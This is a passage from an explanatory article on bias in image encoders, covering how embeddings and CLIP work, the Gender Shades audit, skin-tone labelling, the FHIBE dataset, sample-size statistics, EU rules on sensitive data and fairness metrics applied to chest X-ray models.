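# Bias in learned visual representations: finding, measuring and reducing it

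## What image models learn and what bias means here

Software that handles photographs usually starts by using a neural network called an encoder to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Other programs then use the embedding to recognise a face, sort a photo library or flag a diseased retina. Researchers also call an embedding a learned representation, because the encoder learns how to produce it from millions or billions of example images rather than following rules that people wrote. Bias in learned visual representations means that embeddings work less well for some groups of people than for others, or associate groups with stereotypes. A group here is a set of people who share a demographic label, such as an age band, sex, ancestry or skin tone.

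The encoder should be studied separately because many products often share one. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta encoder that stays frozen, or is not retrained, while small modules on top of it detect objects, outline them or estimate depth. A flaw in such an encoder can affect everything that depends on it, but does not always do so. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) cites many studies in which bias in the embeddings did not carry over to the downstream task. An auditor therefore has to examine both the embeddings and the finished system.

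### From a picture to a list of numbers

ViT-B/16 is a common mid-sized encoder. In the tests in *LeVLJEPA* (2026), software shrinks each image until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops it to the central 224 by 224 square. The encoder divides that square into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, mixes information between the patches over many layers, and outputs 768 numbers that summarise the whole picture. A single number seldom means anything by itself, but the 768 numbers, treated as coordinates, define a direction, and pictures with similar content tend to have similar directions.

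Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings $a$ and $b$ agree in direction:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The score is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' vector lengths. It is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) score exactly 1, because doubling every entry changes a list's length but not its direction.

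A hospital that wants to detect an eye disease can run its scans through a frozen encoder and train a probe, a small classifier that takes only the embeddings as input. Auditors also train probes to find out whether an embedding reveals attributes such as a patient's sex. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of retinal images, uses logistic regression probes, which multiply each number in the embedding by a learned weight, add the results and convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. It uses the same probe configuration for every encoder and warns that other settings could change comparisons with small margins, so a difference of a point or so between two encoders may depend on the configuration.

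Zero-shot classification needs no further training, but it needs a second encoder that turns text into embeddings comparable with those of images. The user writes some labels ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog"), the text encoder embeds them, and the image gets the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Search uses the same comparison to rank a collection of images by their similarity to one written query. A face matcher compares the embeddings of two face photographs and classifies them as the same person if the similarity passes a threshold.

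### Three kinds of training

The oldest of the three main training methods uses labelled classes. People sort images into categories, and the network learns to predict the category. The standard example is ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A final layer converts the embedding into a probability for each class, and training adjusts the whole network to raise the probability of the right class. Afterwards, developers can discard the final layer and keep the encoder. The distinctions the encoder has learned depend heavily on which classes people chose.

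Self-supervised training uses a task built from the images themselves instead of human labels. In one version, the network must give similar embeddings to two altered views of a picture, such as two different crops. In another, it must predict the pixels or features of a missing part of the picture. Siméoni and colleagues used a method of this kind to train their largest model, which has 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and then used that model to train smaller ones. Training without labels does not make the result neutral, because somebody still selected the photographs and the network can learn whatever regularly appears together in them.

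The third recipe pairs images with captions. Its best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. A batch of $N$ pairs gives $N^2$ ways to match an image with a text, of which only $N$ are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers it for the other $N^2-N$. With their batch size of 32,768, that makes about a billion wrong pairings per step. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network trained on labelled classes, without using any of ImageNet's training images. Newer models such as SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder train on more than 40 billion pairs, and *LeVLJEPA* trains without the wrong pairings.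 An encoder can learn far more from captions than from a fixed list of classes, including how people on the internet tend to describe one another.

### Performance gaps, association bias and group imbalance

Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) acknowledge at the start of their survey, *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, that "bias" has many meanings in this field. Two problems that go by that name are often confused, though either can occur without the other. A performance gap is a difference between groups in how often the model errs. Association bias is a link between a group and a concept, such as men and engineering, in the data or in the model.

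A model can perform worse for one group without associating that group more strongly with a label. Suppose a probe screens 100 younger and 100 older patients for eye disease, and 50 people in each group are ill. Among the younger patients, it misses 5 ill people and wrongly flags 5 healthy ones, an error rate of 10%. Among the older patients, it misses 20 and wrongly flags 20, an error rate of 40%. The probe flags 50 people in each group, so it doesn't associate either age group more strongly with disease. An auditor who compared only the flagging rates would find nothing wrong, even though older patients got four times as many errors.

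A model can be equally accurate for men and women and still associate them with different labels. Radford and colleagues asked CLIP to classify photographs of members of the US Congress as men or women, and it got every one right. They then gave it a set of labels that commercial image services had returned for the same photographs. CLIP disproportionately assigned labels about hair and appearance, such as "brown hair" and "blonde", to women, and "executive" and "doctor" to men. With a separate list of 300 occupations, the top labels for both sexes were sensible ones like "lawmaker". Only when the researchers lowered the cut-off to 0.5% probability did "nanny" and "housekeeper" appear for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. How much these weak associations matter depends on whether a product shows them to users.

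Many failures are both unevenly distributed errors and demeaning associations. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP classify 10,000 face photographs using a label list that included animals and words for criminals. CLIP put about 14% of the images of Black people into the non-human categories, compared with under 8% for every other group. The choice of labels also had a large effect. CLIP assigned a crime-related or non-human label to 29.5% of the images of people aged 10 to 19, and adding the single option "child" cut that to 14.7%. Zero-shot results like these apply only to the model with that list of labels, so anyone who changes the list has to measure again.

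Group imbalance is a difference in how often groups appear in the data, or in how often the model assumes them when the picture gives no evidence. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dataset that is meant to be evenly split but in which 80% of the images show only men. To test the model, they gave CLIP the labels "man" and "woman" for 8,000 general ImageNet pictures. A model with no imbalance would, on average, give both labels the same probability. Search results can also be imbalanced. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which gender-neutral queries to CLIP returned about 6.4 men in every ten images, though any imbalance in the searched collection would contribute to that number.

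Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call this imbalance "representation bias". The name is confusing because "representation" is also the ordinary word for an embedding, and their own paper uses "representation size" for the length of one. A newcomer would naturally take representation bias to mean any bias in the learned features. Dehdashtian and colleagues use a nearly identical phrase for video features that recognise actions from a frame or two and ignore the motion. The term "group imbalance" avoids this confusion. It also distinguishes the imbalance from association bias, which responds differently to balanced data. In the CLIP experiments, a short final stretch of training on such data largely countered the imbalance, while association bias changed only gradually.

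### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made performance gaps in face analysis widely known. Buolamwini and Gebru first built a new set of test images, because the existing collections could hardly have revealed the problem. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of public figures, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. The new set contained official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries chosen for their high share of women in parliament and for the range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of skin. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", since a judgement from a photograph can easily be one step off. They labelled each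 person's sex based on name, title and appearance.

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through commercial gender classification products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, which labeled each face "male" or "female". They left face matching, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, to future work. People still wrongly cite the study's gender classification figures as error rates for face recognition.

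| Error rate in 2017 (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A vendor might have advertised the figures in the top row. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would have shown a smaller gap, and for Face++ it would have hidden that darker-skinned men had the lowest error rate. The worst results are for an intersectional group, one whose members share several labels.

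Poorer photographs from the African parliaments could have explained some of this. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were of consistent quality and the members had a wide range of skin tones. The pattern held, with Microsoft's product misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Differences between countries' photographs therefore cannot fully explain the errors. The result does not show that skin colour is the cause, and the two researchers suggest that facial shape or the way people present their gender might vary with it. The vendors published nothing about their training data, so outsiders could not determine the cause.

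All three vendors released new versions within about seven months of learning about the original tests. In August 2018, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested the updated products on the same portraits. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer errors on darker-skinned women, and no group did worse. They also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Publicly naming the vendors seems to have helped, although there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos to compare.

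These numbers are now out of date. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reports that IBM told Congress in June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. Microsoft closed gender inference to new customers in June 2022 and gave existing ones until June 2023 to stop using it, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer distributes the test set because European data protection law now covers many of the portraits. It offers the products' original responses instead, as its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains.

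### The order of work

An audit of a modern encoder still follows much the same method. The auditor first chooses the groups and finds test images that contain enough people from each, because the audit cannot produce results for a group that is missing from the test set. The auditor then runs separate tests for performance gaps and for associations. The next step is to look for the cause in the data, the training or the architecture, which the Gender Shades team could not do from outside. It makes sense to choose a correction only after that, since collecting more photographs of a group will do little if the problem is how the captions describe its members.

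The last step is to check the corrected model, preferably on new images and with the same scoring rules as before, because the rules can greatly affect the measured error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, but counted only the answers in which its system was more than 99% confident. The follow-up audit found an error rate of 16.97%.

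## Choosing the groups, the labels and the test images

Before running the model, an auditor has to decide which groups to compare, who will determine each person's group, and which photographs to use. A poor decision can hide a performance gap or produce a false one, and statistical analysis can seldom correct the error later.

### Sex, ancestry and age

Datasets record different things as sex or gender. CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs often used to test bias corrections, has a single yes-or-no label called "Male". Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, point out that annotators assigned this label from people's appearance, and that the documentation gives little information about who the annotators were or how they settled unclear cases. A gap calculated from this label is a gap between people who looked male and people who looked female to unknown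 annotators.

In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe FHIBE, a collection of photographs they built at Sony AI for bias tests. They asked people for their pronouns, which most people share openly, instead of their gender identity or sex, which can be more sensitive. They also asked for ancestry (five world regions, divided into 20 subregions) instead of race, because racial categories differ from country to country. People could choose more than one ancestry.

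Age is the simplest attribute to record, and a number is more useful than a category. FHIBE gives each person's age in whole years in each photograph, so an auditor can set the age bands later. CelebA's only age label is "Young". But FHIBE's subjects are all adults, so it could not have revealed CLIP's tendency to give crime-related or non-human labels to people aged 10 to 19.

### Skin tone

Many audits since Gender Shades have used the Fitzpatrick scale. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, explain that the scale originally described how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, from type I, which always burns, to type VI, which never does. It began with four types for white skin and later gained two for brown and black skin, so it separates lighter skin more finely than darker skin. Up to half of dermatologists also use it to describe race or ethnicity, which it does not measure.

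Ellis Monk of Harvard University designed the ten-shade Monk scale to cover a wider range of skin tones without giving annotators too many options. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), including Monk, tested the scale on 1,515 photographs of 19 people. Each photograph got five ratings from each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. The median rating was within one point of Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people.

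Ratings still varied with where the annotators lived. In a smaller test with ten professional photographers, those in India tended to rate one subject between 3 and 5, while those in the United States tended to rate the same person between 5 and 7. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend at least ten ratings per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. Even a one-point difference can move people across the line when an auditor splits the scale into "lighter" and "darker". Auditors can check for this by shifting the line by a point and seeing whether the gap between the groups remains. *Skin Deep* (2023), another annotation study, suggests that annotators may agree less about patches of skin without a face, and reports that the order of the shades affects how uncertain they feel.

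Software can instead calculate skin colour from the pixels. It first converts them to CIELAB, a colour space in which $L^*$ is lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), $a^*$ runs from green to red and $b^*$ from blue to yellow. The most common measure is the individual typology angle:

$$\mathrm{ITA}=\arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180^\circ}{\pi}$$

Angles above 28° roughly correspond to Fitzpatrick types I to III. The formula leaves out $a^*$, so Thong and colleagues propose recording $L^*$ by itself and adding a second measure, the hue angle:

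$$h^*=\arctan\left(\frac{b^*}{a^*}\right)$$

Suppose two faces both have $L^*=65$ and $b^*=20$, but $a^*$ is 12 for one and 16 for the other. Both have a typology angle of about 37°, but their hue angles are 59° and 51°, on opposite sides of the 55° line that Thong and colleagues draw between yellower and redder skin.

Measuring skin hue as well as lightness can reveal imbalances that lightness alone misses. In FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs, about 34% of the images show darker skin, but under 5% show skin that is both darker and yellower. Thong and colleagues also tested Twitter's photo-cropping program by giving it two faces and recording which one it kept. They estimate that it kept the lighter face over the darker one about 61% of the time and the redder face over the yellower one about 58% of the time.

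Pixel measures of skin tone change with the lighting, so Schumann and colleagues consider them less reliable for photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions. Thong and colleagues answer that an image model has only the apparent colour to work with, so an audit should measure that. Both are right, but a gap between groups defined by apparent colour could come from dark skin or from dim lighting. FHIBE helps separate the two because its subjects reported both their natural skin tone and how it appeared in each photograph. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) treats skin tone as a point in CIELAB instead of using fixed skin types, but its colour values come from a proprietary model that outsiders cannot easily check.

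### Who assigns the label

People know their own age, ancestry and pronouns better than anyone looking at their picture. But asking them is expensive, and outsiders cannot verify most of the answers. Schumann and colleagues also note that photographs collected this way tend to be tidier than the images a model is given in use.

Annotators can label any photograph, even one from the web whose subject can't be contacted. Their labels record how a person looks to them. This is sometimes the right thing to measure, because an encoder also works only from appearance, and a stereotype about women can affect anyone the model treats as a woman. Self-reported labels are better for testing whether a product works equally well for the women who use it.

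Classifiers are the cheapest way to label images, and the only affordable way for a training set with hundreds of millions of them, such as LAION-400M. But most classifiers need another program to find the face first, and if that program misses darker-skinned people more often, the audit will leave out more of them. A classifier may also fail on the same people as the model under test, which hides some of the model's errors. For example, if a model errs on 10 of 20 short-haired women and 4 of 80 other women, its true error rate for women is 14%. If the classifier labels all the short-haired women as men, the measured rate for women is 4 in 80, or 5%.

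Random mistakes in group labels are less harmful, but they too make gaps look smaller. If a model errs on 20% of one group and 5% of another of the same size, and annotators put a random tenth of each group into the other, the measured error rates are 18.5% and 6.5%, so the gap falls from 15 points to 12.

Xiang and colleagues object to guessing race or gender from photographs at all. According to research they cite, such guesses can entrench stereotypes, cause psychological harm when wrong, and undermine anything that later relies on the labels. An annotator who has to choose between two sexes, or pick a race from a short list, must treat these as visible facts about a face. A classifier trained on the answers then applies the same categories to millions of people.

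Without group labels, however, an auditor cannot measure gaps between groups. In Gender Shades, such an auditor could have calculated only the overall error rates and would have missed the much higher ones for darker-skinned women. Xiang and colleagues themselves list not checking for bias among the unsatisfactory options that developers now have. Their objection is weakest against labels that people give themselves, which is a good reason to pay for those. Where that is impossible, perceived labels still seem better than none, as long as the auditor calls them perceived and reports how often the annotators disagreed.

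### FHIBE and the alternatives

FHIBE shows how much work it takes to collect self-reported labels. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Online crowdwork companies recruited the subjects, who submitted photographs of themselves, including old ones. Subjects supplied their own demographic labels, and professional annotators marked body parts and outlines. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* that checkers could not change a subject's age, pronouns or ancestry, but could add a second opinion on visible features such as apparent skin tone.

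Every subject signed a consent form written to comply with EU data protection law, and can withdraw at any time without losing the payment. When a subject withdraws, Sony issues a new version of the dataset and tells all users to delete the old one, according to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Withdrawal does not affect studies or software that others have already derived from the data. The median payment to subjects was 12 times the local minimum wage.

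The team collected 28,703 images for about $308,500 and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and the data platform. The total is roughly $74 per released image, excluding the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. They dropped 6,868 images because they were of poor quality or didn't meet the specification, and 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms.

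Xiang and colleagues removed a further 3,848 images because the people who sent them might not have been the people pictured. They suspect that good pay attracted some of the fraud, since the recruiters offered more for groups that were hard to find, such as older people. The removed images more often showed older and lighter-skinned people, so removing them changed the balance of the set. A manual search for a random sample of 400 of the remaining subjects found photographs of 14 online. The team removed those 14, but the result suggests that around 3.5% of the subjects nobody searched for by hand may also be doubtful.

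FHIBE is diverse but not representative. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe, and older and lighter-skinned people are under-represented. All subjects had to pass an English test, and residents of mainland China and of four US states, including California and Texas, could not take part.

Several other collections are larger. Meta's Casual Conversations, which has two versions, contains videos of paid volunteers. Meta's FACET contains photographs licensed from a photo provider and labelled by annotators. The figures in the table come from Xiang and colleagues' comparison. The last row gives the Vendi score, which is higher for more varied images.

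| | FHIBE | Casual Conversations v1 | Casual Conversations v2 | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images or video frames | 10,318 | 45,186 | 26,467 | 31,702 |
| People | 1,981 | 3,011 | 5,567 | unknown |
| Source of gender or pronoun labels | subjects | subjects | subjects | annotators |
| Source of skin tone labels | subjects | annotators | annotators | annotators |
| Share from Africa | 44.7% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% (estimate) |
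| Vendi score | 69.6 | 28.7 | 41.9 | 93.5 |

Casual Conversations mostly shows heads and shoulders indoors, with the person facing the camera, so it suits tests of face analysis better than tests of general encoders. FACET has the most varied scenes of the four, but its subjects never agreed to take part. FairFace consists of photographs from the web and supplied the 10,000 faces in the CLIP test by Agarwal and colleagues. Crowd workers sorted its photographs into seven race categories, two sexes and several age bands. These labels make it convenient for comparing racial groups, but the objection about guessing applies to them in full.

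FHIBE's images are less varied than FACET's, and the people in them are usually near the centre of the frame. Many models did better on FHIBE than on web photographs, so its error rates probably understate those in real use. An auditor could use FHIBE for its trustworthy labels and FACET for its harder scenes. Their results will sometimes conflict, as they did on whether person detectors work better for lighter or darker skin.

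The licence also bars users from training models on FHIBE, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. Users may not predict the subjects' gender, race or ethnicity, so anyone planning to train a probe for those attributes should check the terms first. The licence also prohibits using FHIBE to evaluate tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition, and some high-risk tools used in education and work.

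### How many images each group needs

A measured error rate is an estimate, and with few images it can be far from the rate the model would show on many more. The 95% Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. For a measured rate $\hat p$ on $n$ images, with $z=1.96$, its two ends are:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

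With 5 errors in 50 images, the measured error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 21%. With 100 errors in 1,000 images, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 8% to 12%. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many images.

Intersectional groups often have too few images to measure error rates precisely. Dividing FHIBE by pronoun, age band, ancestry subregion and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images. A model that errs on one image in three would get all nine right about 2.6% of the time if the images were independent, so a perfect score on nine images is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly one third. FHIBE also has about six images per main subject, and a model's results on images of the same person tend to be similar. Nine images may show only two people, in which case this calculation overstates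 the certainty of the result.

Even published comparisons can rest on a few errors. Thong and colleagues tested the face matcher ArcFace on 1,000 pairs of photographs and reported an accuracy of 96.77% for darker, yellower skin and 92.55% for darker, redder skin. Those percentages correspond to 4 errors in 124 pairs and 12 in 161. A difference that large would appear by chance more than one time in ten even if the matcher worked equally well for both groups, so it is weak evidence of a gap and a reason to collect more pairs.

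Searching for the worst-served group can also produce false positives. The 1,234 groups form about 761,000 pairs, and a test with the usual 5% threshold could flag about 38,000 of those pairs even if the model treated everyone equally. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the best- and worst-served groups, they excluded groups with fewer than ten people and divided the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Ten people is a low minimum, because an auditor needs roughly 430 independent images in each group to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10% four times out of five.

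Merging groups gives larger samples but can hide the bias an auditor is looking for, as splitting the Gender Shades results by sex alone would have done. FHIBE has a median of 42 images per group when divided only by pronoun, age and skin tone, and FACET has 284 for the equivalent division. A sensible plan is to name a few intersectional groups in advance, collect enough images for those, and treat any apparent bias in the smaller groups as a reason to run a new test.

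### Sensitive data under EU law

A company may prefer to test its system on its own users, but in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data. These include racial or ethnic origin and health (the list is reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*). Age and sex are not on the list. Skin tone is not named either, but a skin tone label might reveal ethnic origin. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, describes how the ban kept developers from collecting such data to correct bias. Explicit consent is one exception to the ban, and Sony relied on it for FHIBE.

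The EU's AI Act created another permission in Article 10(5), which allowed only providers of high-risk systems, the category with the strictest duties, to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The new article keeps the permission and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. For these added groups, the bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The extension does not require them to test for bias. The duties for high-risk systems, which include examining data for bias, start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

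CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate* reports that EU data protection authorities recommended a narrower rule, which would allow such processing only where the risk of harm from bias is demonstrably serious. The final text does not contain that threshold, but it still requires the organisation to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must also secure the data it processes, limit its reuse and record why it was needed.

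Two of the conditions affect how an auditor works. No other party may receive or access the sensitive data, so an outside auditor may have to send test code to the company and get back only totals. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It should finish checking the corrected model before declaring the bias corrected, because it cannot repeat the test with the same labels after deleting them.

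## Measuring unequal accuracy and ruling out other explanations

The auditor runs the model on the test images and compares its answers with the correct labels separately for each group. The result depends on which errors the auditor counts, so two common measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Even a gap that appears on every measure may come from differences in the pose, lighting or framing of the photographs.

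### Ways to count errors

The simplest measure is accuracy per group, the share of each group's images that the model labels correctly. If a model correctly labels 98% of 900 people in one group and 68% of 100 people in another, its overall accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 68%. Worst-group accuracy rises only when the model improves for the people it serves worst. A developer can shrink the gap in accuracy between groups, however, by making the model worse for everyone else.

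Accuracy also combines two kinds of error. In a yes-or-no task such as detecting a disease, the true positive rate is the share of real cases that the model finds. The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom it flags. A model satisfies equalised odds if both rates are the same for every group. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only one of the rates to match, usually the true positive rate.

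Precision is the share of flagged people who really have the condition. Calibration concerns scores instead of yes-or-no answers. If a model is calibrated within each group, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 have the condition. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores can still lead to unequal precision. Suppose a hospital flags everyone who scores above 0.5. If the flagged people in one group all score 0.9 and those in another all score 0.6, precision is 90% for the first group and 60% for the second.

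Detectors draw a box around each person or face. The box is rarely exactly right, so researchers score its overlap with the true box by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. A box of the right size, 100 pixels wide but 10 pixels too far to the left, scores 90/110, or 0.82. In their tests on FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues averaged the share of people found at ten cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. The box in this example passes seven of the ten, so that person counts as 0.7. This measure, average recall, leaves out false alarms, which are hard to assign to groups because a box around a lamp post, for example, contains no person.

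An auditor also has to choose between subtracting and dividing. Error rates of 1% and 2% differ by one percentage point, and so do rates of 30% and 31%, but only in the first case does one group get twice as many errors. Ratios are unstable when errors are rare. Microsoft's 2017 gender classifier made no errors on lighter-skinned men in Gender Shades, so nobody can calculate a ratio to that group at all. It also matters whether the auditor divides errors or successes. Xiang and colleagues divide median scores, where higher is better:

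$$D=1-\frac{\text{median score of the worst group}}{\text{median score of the best group}}$$

If two groups have median scores of 0.90 and 0.95, $D$ is only 0.05, but the worse group is twice as far from a perfect score. Publishing both groups' scores lets readers make either comparison.

### Equal error rates, unequal precision

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people in group A, of whom 200 have a disease, and 1,000 in group B, of whom 100 have it. In each group, the model finds 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 10% of the people without the disease.

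| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Cases found | 180 | 90 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 80 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 69% | 50% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups and satisfies equalised odds. Yet a flagged person in group A probably has the disease, while a flagged person in group B has about a 50% chance of having it. This is because the base rate, the share of people who have the disease, is lower in group B, so there are fewer cases to find and more healthy people to flag by mistake.

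Chouldechova gives the general relation. With base rate $p$, precision PPV, false positive rate FPR, and the share of cases missed FNR:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, their false positive rates and miss rates cannot both match. To raise group B's precision to 69% while still finding 90% of its cases, the model would have to cut false alarms in that group from 90 to 40. Healthy people in group A would then be more than twice as likely as those in group B to get a false alarm. Finding all 100 cases in group B without reducing false alarms would raise its precision to only 53%.

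The formula came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that its scores were calibrated and its precision was the same for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. In that data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.

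Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for people with the condition in both groups, and the same average score for people without it. Call those two averages $s_1$ and $s_0$. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate:

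$$p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0=p$$

Rearranging gives $s_0=p\,(1-s_1+s_0)$. If two groups have the same $s_1$ and $s_0$ but different values of $p$, this equation can hold for both only when $s_0=0$ and $s_1=1$, that is, when prediction is perfect. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can almost meet all three conditions only if its predictions are almost perfect or the base rates are almost equal.

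Vendors and critics can therefore often find a measure that supports their view of a product's fairness, so auditors should choose the main measure before they see the results. They should also be wary of precision figures from test sets with an artificial mix of cases. On a set where half the people have the disease, the model in the table would have a precision of 90% for both groups.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

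The choice of measure should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so by accuracy the model in the table does the same harm in both groups, with 100 errors in each. If a missed case does 10 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the total harm is 280 units in group A and 190 in group B.

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared groups on underdiagnosis, the error of classifying an ill patient as healthy, for software that helps hospitals decide whom to treat first. They chose this error because an underdiagnosed patient moves down the queue, whereas a patient with the wrong disease label still sees a doctor, who may notice the mistake.

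The researchers trained the same kind of network on three public collections of chest X-rays, from a Boston hospital, Stanford Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three combined (707,626 images). One of the network's outputs was "no finding", meaning none of the listed diseases. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a disease label whom the network marked "no finding". The researchers used the same cut-off for all groups and averaged the results of five training runs.

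In the Boston data, the only collection that records race and insurance type, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. The network also underdiagnosed women and younger adults most in the Stanford data, but in the NIH data it underdiagnosed men and people over 80 most. The NIH images come from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and only about 1% of the images show people over 80.

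Groups whose disease was missed more often generally had fewer false alarms. Random noise would have increased both errors, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the network was selectively classifying these patients as healthy. That description seems right, but it doesn't establish the cause, because a network with calibrated scores and a single cut-off can produce the same pattern in any group where illness is rarer.

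The gaps tended to follow a different pattern when the researchers calculated how often a "no finding" result was wrong, with the network doing better for women than for men and for younger people than for older ones. A network can miss ill young patients twice as often as ill older ones and still be wrong less often when it clears a young patient. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young patients are ill, and the network clears 30% of them along with 90% of the healthy ones. It clears 60 ill people and 720 healthy ones, so about 8% of its clear results are wrong. If 700 of 1,000 older patients are ill, and it clears 15% of them along with 70% of the healthy ones, it clears 105 ill people and 210 healthy ones, so 33% of its clear results are wrong.

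A doctor deciding whether to rely on a single negative result needs to know how often negative results are wrong. For sorting a queue, the underdiagnosis rate is the better measure, because the people harmed are ill patients who aren't examined in time. But even that rate depends on the labels, which software extracted from doctors' reports. If the doctors missed disease more often in Black patients, the labels contain the same mistakes, and the network is scored as correct when it repeats them. The true gap could then be larger than the measured one.

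In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same bias in CheXzero, a model that had never been trained on disease labels. CheXzero started as a copy of CLIP and was then trained on the Boston X-rays and their written reports. It uses zero-shot classification, with text prompts such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

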